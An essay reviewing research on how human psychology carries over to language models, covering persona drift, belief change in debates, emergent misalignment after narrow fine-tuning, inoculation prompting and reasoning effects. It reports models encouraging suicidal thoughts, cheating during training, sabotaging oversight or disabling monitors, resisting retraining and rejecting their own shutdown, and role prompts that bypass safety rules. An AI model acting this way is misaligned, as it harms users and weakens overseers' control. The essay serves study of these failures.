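Rozen and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, a 57-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure Schwartz's values. Each model completed it 300 times under each kind of prompt, each time within a single conversation. With plain instructions, the answers did not reproduce the circular arrangement of values found in humans. The models either gave nearly the same answers every time or contradicted themselves on questions about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model is not like an individual with coherent priorities.

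The contradictions support this conclusion, but the near-identical answers do not. Schwartz's circle describes differences between people, so one person with very stable values who filled in the questionnaire 300 times would not produce it either.

The circle did appear when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who held one value, such as obeying all rules and laws. For Gemini Pro at its least random setting, the discrepancy from the human pattern fell from 0.87 to 0.11. The models rated the values next to the one in the prompt high and those opposite it low, although the prompt mentioned none of them. Models have evidently learned which values go together in people. But if one sentence can replace one coherent set of values with another, coherence within one conversation doesn't show that the model will have the same values in the next.

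### Long conversations

Post-training is supposed to make one character, the Assistant, a model's default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly it sets that default in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the model's average when it answered as itself. This gave a direction in the model's activations, the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its default character.

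Another model then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. In one such conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

The data suggest that models leave character mostly in response to what the user has just written, rather than gradually over time as the usual name, persona drift, implies. The user's latest message predicted a reply's position on the axis well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but it hardly predicted how far the position had moved since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Some conversations led users to write things that pulled the model out of character. *Drift No More?* (2025) also found that models' divergence from a reference does not keep growing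 with every turn. Limiting the length of conversations would therefore address only part of the problem.

A model that has left its default character, the Assistant, doesn't necessarily behave badly. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Across all roles, distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

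Lu and colleagues reduced the harm by setting a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

h stands for the activations in a layer, v for the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ for the position along it and τ for the minimum. For example, if v has length 1 and the minimum is 5, the formula raises a position of 3 to 5 by adding 2v. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. This remedy has no close counterpart for people. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to get around safety rules, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

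A model's opinions can also change while its character stays the same. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded models' views and the actions they chose in related tasks, before and after a debate or a long reading. In the debates, two models argued about moral dilemmas and safety questions. The readings were political texts. The table shows how often the position changed.

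| Model | Stated view, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated view, after reading | Action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its stated views, so asking only about its views would have missed some of the change. When one model tried to persuade another, stated views shifted within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

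These rates probably overstate how unstable the models are in general, because Geng and colleagues picked debate topics on which models often disagree. Not every change is a failure, since a reasonable person may also change their mind after hearing a good argument, and the rates don't separate responses to good arguments from responses to bad ones.

### More thinking

Madur also compared each model's answers to 100 moral scenarios with its reasoning mode off and on. (Gemini 3 Flash cannot turn reasoning off completely, so Madur compared its minimal and low settings.) The verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash and in up to 9% for the others. The ethical theory the model named as the basis for its verdict, such as utilitarianism, changed more often, in 9–19% of scenarios.

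Chance explains some of the cases in which reasoning appeared to give a model a new justification for the same verdict. When models answered repeatedly in a single mode, the theory they named varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, and the verdict varied on at most 7. Average reasoning length also ranged from 33 tokens in Claude to 2,639 in Qwen3.5, so Claude's stability is weak evidence of how it would answer after longer reasoning.

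Reasoning may help more with hard cases. On the 21 scenarios that divided the models, the average number of agreeing pairs, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with reasoning, but the rise is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran. Reasoning did not make the models more consistent between wordings, and two of them became slightly less consistent.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) examined whether models change their moral judgments in the right direction. They told nine models that experts or a majority favoured a certain answer, then divided the share of wrong answers the models corrected by the share of right answers they abandoned. The ratio averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones, which suggests that models can't tell good moral advice from bad.

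However, the models had initially agreed with the moral answer key only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing between two options would achieve. If the key is unrelated to a model's judgments, the answers it marks "right" and "wrong" are two random samples of those judgments. The model should then abandon both equally often, which would give a ratio near 1. Kim and Flanigan also had a result that doesn't depend on the key. When they asked for brief reasoning before the answer, models followed the suggestions more often in both directions.

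In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), training a model to argue better did not improve its judgment. For each of 156 dilemmas from classic literature, a small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the winning arguments. Its ratings of argument quality broadly matched those of human judges, at least where people had a clear preference.

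| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model wrote "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. It became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but no better at resisting a one-sided story and slightly worse at understanding fables. A developer who measured only consistency would have counted the training as a success. The result comes from one small model trained on its own verdicts, and it might have learned more from a better judge's verdicts.

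### Whether a decent character stays decent on reflection

An optimistic argument about alignment is that a model with decent values will keep them when it reflects, because a decent person who thinks hard about cruelty does not come to favour it. Few verdicts changed in Madur's experiment, which fits this argument. But reflection that doesn't change verdicts doesn't correct mistaken ones either, as happened with the philosophers. Reflection can even strengthen an error. Strandberg and colleagues' participants moved further from their original views when they had to give reasons, because they were defending opinions they had never held.

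Reflective equilibrium does not guarantee decency either. It requires principles and judgments to agree, and someone whose judgments are consistently cruel could achieve that by adopting cruel principles. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), however, associates greater coherence in models with greater accuracy and truthfulness. That may well hold when most of a model's initial judgments are sound, since bringing the rest into line with them would correct errors, but coherence gives no protection when the errors agree with each other.

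*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares all of training to Rawls's method. Pretraining text supplies the initial judgments, human preferences filter them, and repeated rounds of criticism and revision bring them into line with principles. The comparison leaves out that people using Rawls's method revise their own judgments for reasons they accept, whereas developers and judges decide what to reward in training. The model may therefore learn to give the answers they want without having examined anything. Later training, even on a narrow task, can change the model's character again.

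A direct test would have a model state its principles, judge many cases and resolve the conflicts between them. Researchers could repeat this from different starting prompts and check whether the model arrived at the same values each time and acted on them in new conversations. None of these experiments did all of this. The analogy has so far held in part for behaviour, since large models, like people, combine orderly general preferences with answers that are easily changed. More reflection has done little to make the answers of either more stable.

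### Whether every agent defends its goals

A more pessimistic argument predicts that any agent will protect the goals it already has, good or bad. For example, an agent that wants to preserve forests would preserve fewer of them if someone changed its goal, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. The argument applies only to agents whose goals concern the future and stay the same long enough to guide their plans, and it fails if one of those goals is to accept correction.

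Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs that language models prefer to keep their current values. They took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked and described a future in which the model's ranking had reversed. They then compared the model's rating of that future with the gap in utility between the two outcomes. Larger models tended more to reject reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers note that this doesn't show the models would resist a change. A useful control would be to describe the same reversal in somebody else's preferences. If a model rated that just as low, its ratings would reflect a general aversion to bad values rather than a preference for keeping its own.

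Some models have acted to preserve their existing values when told that developers would retrain them. But the claim that any agent would do this is too strong, since GPT-5 changed more than half of its stated positions in a ten-round debate. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly describes models whose values shift when a question is subjective and uncertain but stay rigid when someone tries to correct them.

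An agent can defend its values in one situation and let them change in another, because it can only resist a change that it notices. Participants in Strandberg and colleagues' study would probably have objected to an announced plan to reverse their politics, but they accepted half of the reversals when the tablet presented these as their own answers. A model might likewise oppose retraining that a prompt describes and still take on different values over a long conversation in which nobody mentions values.

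## Self-image and the spread of misconduct after narrow training

A model that changes its position during a debate starts the next conversation as before, because its weights have not changed. Further training does change the weights, and training on one narrow kind of misconduct can make a model behave badly in general. One possible explanation comes from the familiar idea that a person who keeps doing wrong comes to see themselves as a wrongdoer and behaves like one.

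### What people conclude from their own conduct

One of the two theories behind the idea is self-perception theory, Daryl Bem's proposal that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour when they have no clear feeling to begin with. An outside reason for the act, such as payment, should weaken the inference. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, paid some participants $1 to sign a petition about homelessness. The paid signers were less likely than unpaid ones to see themselves as altruistic, and fewer of them agreed to help with a food drive two days later. Telling participants that they were helpful had the opposite effect.

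Bem's theory has less support from the essay experiments on cognitive dissonance, which he also used it to explain. The replication by Vaidis and colleagues found no significant effect of giving participants a free choice about whether to write the essay.

Labelling theory adds the reactions of others. In Mahoney's account of the theory, *The Effect of Labeling upon Youths in the Juvenile Justice System*, a teenager breaks the law on a whim, the authorities respond, and he comes to see himself as deviant. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2013), in *Formal System Processing of Juveniles*, combined 29 randomised experiments covering 7,304 young offenders. Those who went through the justice system did slightly worse than those diverted from it, by 0.11 standard deviations, and the uncertainty range just included zero. Even if the effect is real, it may not involve self-image, because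 police may watch known offenders more closely. *Labeling, Life Chances, and Adult Crime* found that official intervention in youth increased later crime partly through lost education and employment.

Research on moral licensing reports the opposite pattern, in which people behave worse after doing something good. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) put the effect at 0.31 standard deviations, with larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* found no effect, even with 940 participants, while Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, notes that a large replication project replicated a different study but found a smaller effect. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) offers a possible reason for these mixed results. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when others could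 observe the participants and −0.01 when nobody could, which suggests that licensing depends more on reputation than on self-image.

The important question for alignment is whether one bad act leads to others. Ferguson (2024) found no reliable evidence across two meta-analyses that it does in people, so the analogy is based on a plausible theory with weak evidence behind it.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

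In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The trained model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

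Training on secure code had no such effect. Training on the same insecure code also had no such effect when the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Betley's team suggested that the request explains the code without the need to assume bad intentions.

Harmless training data can also cause misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that GPT-4.1 became misaligned when trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not when trained to express popular ones.

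Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect in GPT-4o with bad advice on topics such as health and law. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. To find the cause inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept or style. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training, then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's answers changed.

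The feature with the most control over misalignment was labeled "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. In pretraining text, it activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web text about villains and domination.

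The misalignment was easy to undo, at least on the tests used. Training Wang and colleagues' model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%.

### Permission to cheat during training

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same kind of spread in more realistic conditions. Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the successful ones. The misalignment extended well beyond coding. They tested, among other things, whether a model would disable the systems that monitored it or frame a human colleague. Unlike the cheating that agents copied from a teammate's record, this tendency was in the weights and carried over to new conversations.

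According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team tried to correct the misalignment with ordinary safety training, which removed it in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable worked much better, reducing misalignment by 75–90%. Anthropic has begun to use this method in training Claude.

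Cheating does not always lead to such broad misconduct. Wang and colleagues also trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly malicious.

Researchers call the remedy inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues demonstrate it with a harmless example:

1. Take training examples that combine a wanted habit with an unwanted one. Here the answers are in capital letters, which the developer wants, and in Spanish, which the developer doesn't.
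2. Add an instruction to every example that asks for the unwanted habit: "You always speak in Spanish."
3. Train the model on these examples as usual.
4. Leave the instruction out when using the model.

The resulting model replied in English, often in capitals. For emergent misalignment, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." With it, models trained on insecure code, cheating or unpopular tastes showed much less misalignment but still learned the narrow behaviour. The instruction's meaning mattered, since a very similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not the hidden errors gave no protection.

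Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so there is less for training to change. If a model gives an answer the probability p, a training step raises the answer's log-odds with a force proportional to

1 − p

Suppose a model would write insecure code 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it. The force is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. Real instructions often work less well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many fail to elicit the unwanted behaviour before training, and cites evidence that instructions that elicit it more strongly also protect better.

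Labelling theory would have predicted the opposite result, that calling a model evil while it learns to do harm would make the harm spread further.

### Misconduct that returns on cue

Inoculation can hide a behaviour instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with other system prompts. Harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought out misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

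In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same formatting as those answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to at most 1% in seven of ten runs when the model was tested without the instruction. The rate was close to 100% when the researchers put the instruction back, and it was also substantial when they used the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters."

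Even Betley's control, in which users requested the insecure code for teaching, turned out to produce some misalignment. A GPT-4.1 model trained on such code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing a class.

Several 2026 studies examine what sets off the return:

- **Similar activations.** In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts revived more of the behaviour when they produced activations closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt. Comparing only the wording predicted this less well.
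- **An invented word.** *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced the instruction with prompts built around a made-up token. Prompts resembling them still increased misalignment, and often did so even when they negated the original.
- **Partial inoculation.** *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a variant that applies the instruction more selectively. Under prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, less of it leaked through than with standard inoculation in all 36 comparisons, though the difference was clear in only 33.

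How well inoculation works also depends on the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt present, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the examples lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Self-written examples and written reasoning both make the experiment more like Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which may be one reason inoculation worked well there.

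### A self-image or a character from the text

Self-perception theory can account for the main results. A model that writes insecure code without being asked would conclude that it is malicious, while a request would give it an outside reason for writing the code, like the dollar for signing the petition. But Marks and colleagues explain the same results without a self-image. On their account, training strengthens whichever character would be most likely to give the trained answers, and the request changes which character that is.

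Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of this:

new odds = old odds × P(answer if malicious) / P(answer if honest)

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that a malicious programmer inserts a security hole unasked in half of all tasks, and an honest one does so by accident in one task out of 1,000. The malicious programmer is 500 times as likely to produce such an example, so a single one raises the odds to 1 to 2. If the user has asked for insecure code and both kinds of programmer comply 90% of the time, both are equally likely to produce the example and the odds do not change.

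The character account has some advantages. Betley's model had not written the insecure code in its training data, so it had no conduct of its own to draw conclusions from. The features that control misalignment also respond to villains in ordinary text. An experiment by Tan and colleagues further supports the account. They taught a model to associate the name Bob with Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Using the prompt "You are Bob" in the second stage limited how much the model learned to answer in Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. A similar test that paired the name Alice with capital letters gave a weaker result.

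*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments that come closest to testing self-image. The researchers trained three models to tell their own news summaries from Claude's. Models that had this training before the harmful training mostly ended up less misaligned. In GPT-4.1, it was the only one of four preparatory tasks that improved all four measures of misalignment. When the researchers instead chose at random which summary to mark as correct, misalignment got worse in the two models they could test.

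This suggests that a model's ability to recognise itself matters. But random labels also teach a model to give wrong answers, and Wang and colleagues showed that wrong answers in other subjects can cause misalignment even when they have nothing to do with the model itself. A better control would use random labels on summaries written by two other models. Training GPT-4.1 to recognise itself after the harmful training reduced its average misalignment score from 0.49 to nearly normal, but so did training it on general-knowledge questions or on correct medical or financial advice.

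Other studies each cover one part of the proposed chain from conduct to self-image to further conduct. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models described themselves as more harmful after harmful training and less so after corrective training. This is a correlation, and the change in behaviour may have caused the change in self-description. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) changed the self-description directly. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject an operation that would end them, although the training data contained no such choices. Self-descriptions can therefore affect conduct, but this result also fits Marks and colleagues' account, in which a statement about what the Assistant is would change the character.

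No experiment so far distinguishes between the two explanations. A test would have to change how a model represents itself without changing the Assistant's character, and it is unclear whether those are different things in a language model.

### A remedy from reasoning about character

The analogy holds for behaviour, and misconduct spreads more clearly in models than in people. It holds in part for moderators, since in both people and models an act has less influence on later conduct when there was an outside reason for it. Whether it holds for the cause is still unresolved. The remedy works in part, because it greatly reduces misalignment under ordinary prompts, but some cues can still bring the misalignment back.

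This case is unusually useful because the analogy with people makes sense of a remedy that sounds counterproductive, which is to ask a model to misbehave while training it on misbehaviour. An act reveals less about a person if someone asked them to do it. Developers could test that idea without settling whether a model has a self-image, and Anthropic found it effective enough to adopt.

The same reasoning did not help predict the remedy's main weakness, which is that prompts resembling the training instruction can bring the misconduct back, even when they say the opposite. Nobody would expect a person who had once played a villain on request to become one again on hearing "never play a villain". Developers who use inoculation therefore need to test the trained model with the original instruction, its opposite and harmless prompts that share a few of its words.

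## How training text, preference training and the task produce human-like effects

If a language model behaves like a person but lacks the person's motive, something else must produce the resemblance. Take a model that sides with a majority. It may have learned from human writing that people in a conversation tend to fall in with each other. Judges may have preferred agreeable answers, so that training rewarded agreement. Or siding with the majority may just be a good way to answer, since agreement is evidence. Each source makes its own prediction:

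| Source | Prediction | What should change the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | The effect exists before post-training and follows how people write about it | Different pretraining text |
| Reward in post-training | The effect appears or grows in post-training | A different reward for the same base model |
| Demands of the task | Any system that uses the evidence well shows the effect, even one that has never read human prose | A different task |

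Researchers can isolate the demands of a task by training a network on that task alone. People recall the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones, and language models often overlook information in the middle of a long text. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained networks from scratch on memory tasks. Networks trained to recall whole lists did so almost perfectly, and those trained to recall only the most recent items did best near the end. GPT-2 networks trained on both tasks favoured the beginning and the end, as people do. This training included no human-written text and no preference training, so the tasks were enough to produce the pattern, though a chatbot may have acquired it in another way.

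### Crossing base models with fine-tuning data

The simplest way to separate imitation from reward is to compare a model before and after post-training, as Cheung and colleagues did for omission bias. But an effect that first appears after fine-tuning may still depend on what the base model had learned. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) addressed this by training each of two base models (OLMo 7B and T5 11B) on each of two collections of example requests and answers (Tulu-2 and Flan). They trained each combination three times with different random seeds.

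If the fine-tuning data determine a model's biases, an OLMo and a T5 fine-tuned on the same data should have similar biases. If pretraining determines them, the OLMo models should have similar biases whatever data they were fine-tuned on.

The researchers measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to a prompt containing something that biases people. For anchoring, the neutral prompt asked how much to allocate for some purpose, and the other prompt first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. They scored each bias from −1 to 1 and used the distance between two models' lists of scores to measure how much their biases differ.

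| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models built on different base models were about 12% further apart than models that shared one. Models fine-tuned on different data were about 4% further apart than models fine-tuned on the same data. The pattern was the same in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

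The cross design also showed that fine-tuning brought out belief bias, while the base model largely determined its direction. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, both base models scored close to zero. After fine-tuning on its usual data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Comparing either model only before and after fine-tuning would have suggested that the data caused the bias, but when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the data, most of the OLMo models' scores stayed negative and most of the T5 models' scores stayed positive.

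Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. However, the groups overlap a good deal, and in a scenario-by-scenario comparison of the models, the fine-tuning data also had a statistically significant influence. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the base model's influence does not come only from its training text. More importantly, both fine-tuning collections consist of example answers, and the main experiment included no preference training, so it cannot show how much reward contributes.

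### What each training stage adds

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo 3 7B from pretraining to the end of post-training. They looked for questions that have many good answers but that the model nearly always answers the same way. When asked for a random popular butterfly, the version fine-tuned on example dialogues chose the monarch every time, and it still did so in 93% of everyday scenarios, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it said 42 in 73% of attempts, but in only 13% of scenarios such as filling in a raffle ticket.

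Preferences that survived the change of scenario were mostly present in the base model already, occurring on 9.8% of the 4,442 questions there and 12.6% in the final model. Preferences tied to one wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Preferences such as a favourite butterfly are not psychological effects, but the same difference between stable and wording-dependent responses may explain why studies disagree about where biases come from, because a test that uses a single wording would tend to pick up what post-training added.

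Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for the mechanism inside models that makes them give up a correct answer when something in the prompt points to a wrong one. They tested four kinds of cue: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example with the wrong label. A psychologist would probably explain the user's suggestion by social influence and the fake earlier answer by commitment. In the models, all four cues relied largely on the same few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Resetting eight heads to the values they had without the cue reversed 69–92% of the switches to wrong answers in three models, while resetting random heads reversed at most 8%. The questions were multiple-choice, and the heads mattered much less when models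 answered freely.

The heads were already active in base models, most of which followed cues when the prompt was plain text. In the chat format that assistants use, most of the base models rarely answered correctly, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change. Comparing models in that format therefore makes post-training look more harmful than it is. When Gupta and colleagues tested six models in chat format before and after post-training, four seemed to yield more afterward. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. About 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, were enough to make a Llama 3.1 base model yield in chat format as much as a model fine-tuned on 939,000.

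A final stage of reinforcement learning, after preference training, strengthened the cues' effect in 12 of 13 before-and-after comparisons. To find out how, the researchers ran each version of a model with the other version's attention patterns in six middle layers. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved each version of Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B 61–73% of the way to the other's behaviour.

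The final stage rewarded answers that could be verified as correct, so it did not reward agreement itself. An effect can therefore grow during training without being rewarded. To attribute an effect to the reward, researchers have to change only the reward, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did when they trained pairs of models with judges with opposite values.

### Six tasks on which thinking aloud hurts people

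None of these experiments predicts which human findings will carry over to models. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tried to predict this from the reasons people fail. They chose six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words, and compared models that answered directly with models that first wrote out their reasoning.

On three of the tasks, the difficulty seemed to come from language or from a habit of generalising, which models might share:

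- **Letter strings.** The model saw 15 strings that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed them too.
- **Faces.** The model saw a face and had to find the same person among five candidates who all fitted the same verbal description.
- **Vehicles with exceptions.** The model sorted ten vehicles into two classes and received feedback, for up to 15 rounds. One feature predicted the class 80% of the time. The licence plate identified each vehicle, so remembering the plates gave a perfect score.

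Written reasoning hurt on all three:

| Task and measure | Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, accuracy | GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Letter strings, accuracy | Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Faces, accuracy | GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Faces, accuracy | Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Vehicles, rounds needed | GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Vehicles, rounds needed | Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

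The largest gap was on the letter strings, where o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% and GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0% on the same problems. Reasoning may not account for the whole gap, since these are two different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no worse on the strings when it reasoned.

The failure is clearest in the vehicle task. With reasoning, GPT-4o plateaued at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by following a rule that is right 80% of the time. People who have to explain their answers also look for a general rule and miss the exceptions. When Liu and colleagues told the models to match licence plates, the disadvantage of reasoning disappeared. Models can therefore do the task with written reasoning, and the problem is what they reason about by default. They may have learned the preference for rules from human explanations, or it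 may be a sensible default for any learner, since most data follow rules. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

On the other three tasks, reasoning did not consistently hurt, and Liu and colleagues explain each by a difference between people and models.

One task was to spot a contradiction between two statements. People get worse at this after trying to explain how both could be true. But the participants in the original study had no training in logic, whereas the models' training text includes a great deal of it. With reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements. Accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had done better than GPT-4o without reasoning.

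Another task was to judge how much water a glass needs so that, when tilted, it spills at the same angle as another glass. People do better when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words. Models probably have no motor imagery for verbal reasoning to disrupt, and reasoning did not significantly change their scores, which were between 31% and 42%.

The last task was to choose the best of four apartments. In the human study, participants saw 48 statements for four seconds each, and those who then deliberated chose worse than those who were distracted. The models had access to all the statements at once and could add up the advantages. When the best apartment was clearly better than the others, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B did worse with reasoning, mainly because it often failed to give an answer.

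These explanations fit the results, but Liu and colleagues did not test them by adding or removing those limits. They acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models may itself have removed the effect seen in humans.

### Newer reasoning models

Later models still lose accuracy on some related tasks when they reason. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) had models infer hidden rules from records of games, much as models had to learn exceptions in the vehicle task. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, while the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were right less than 25% of the time. But this again compares different models, and the version of R1 was small.

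Switching reasoning on and off in a single model avoids that problem. On the letter-level tasks of *SyntaxBench* (2026), such as recognising palindromes, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B.

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more thinking led 30 of 40 open models to read "some" or "or" more literally, which may be the opposite of its effect in people. A listener who hears "some students passed" usually infers that not all did. In several experiments, adults drew this inference less often when they were short of time or had to remember something else, though other researchers dispute that it takes effort. If it does, more thinking should make the inference more common. With more thinking, the share of answers that took "some" to mean "not all" fell by 51 percentage points in Qwen3 32B and by 21 in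 GPT-5, but rose by 9 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The effect of thinking depended on its length. When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3 8B's thinking after 128 tokens, the model drew the everyday inference 37 points more often than with no thinking, as one would expect from people. It drew the inference less often than with no thinking only after more than 512 tokens.

A popular analogy compares a language model's written reasoning to the slow, deliberate thinking that helps people overcome hasty judgments. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with 30 management decisions covering six biases. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. However, the amount of reasoning varied little for some models. GPT-5.1, for example, used about 117 tokens however many it was allowed. Telling models to restate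 the numbers in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five anchoring questions, though with so few questions this could be chance.

### Human limits that models do not share

If a human effect depends on a limit that models lack, the effect should appear in a model given that limit and disappear in people freed from that limit.

Working memory is the easiest limit to impose. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated 20, even when told to answer like participants in an experiment. People can hold about four chunks of information in mind, so the researchers then let the models keep only four short notes and answer from those. This brought scores on the digit test and several others much closer to people's, although the models did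 not always forget the same things people do.

Combining this method with the apartment task would test Liu and colleagues' explanation. If deliberation hurts people because their memory is limited, reasoning should start to hurt a model that has only four notes, and hurt less as the number of notes grows. Deliberation should also stop hurting people who can keep the list of statements in front of them. The model experiment would need a control model that loses the same amount of information at random, since any model chooses worse when it has less information.

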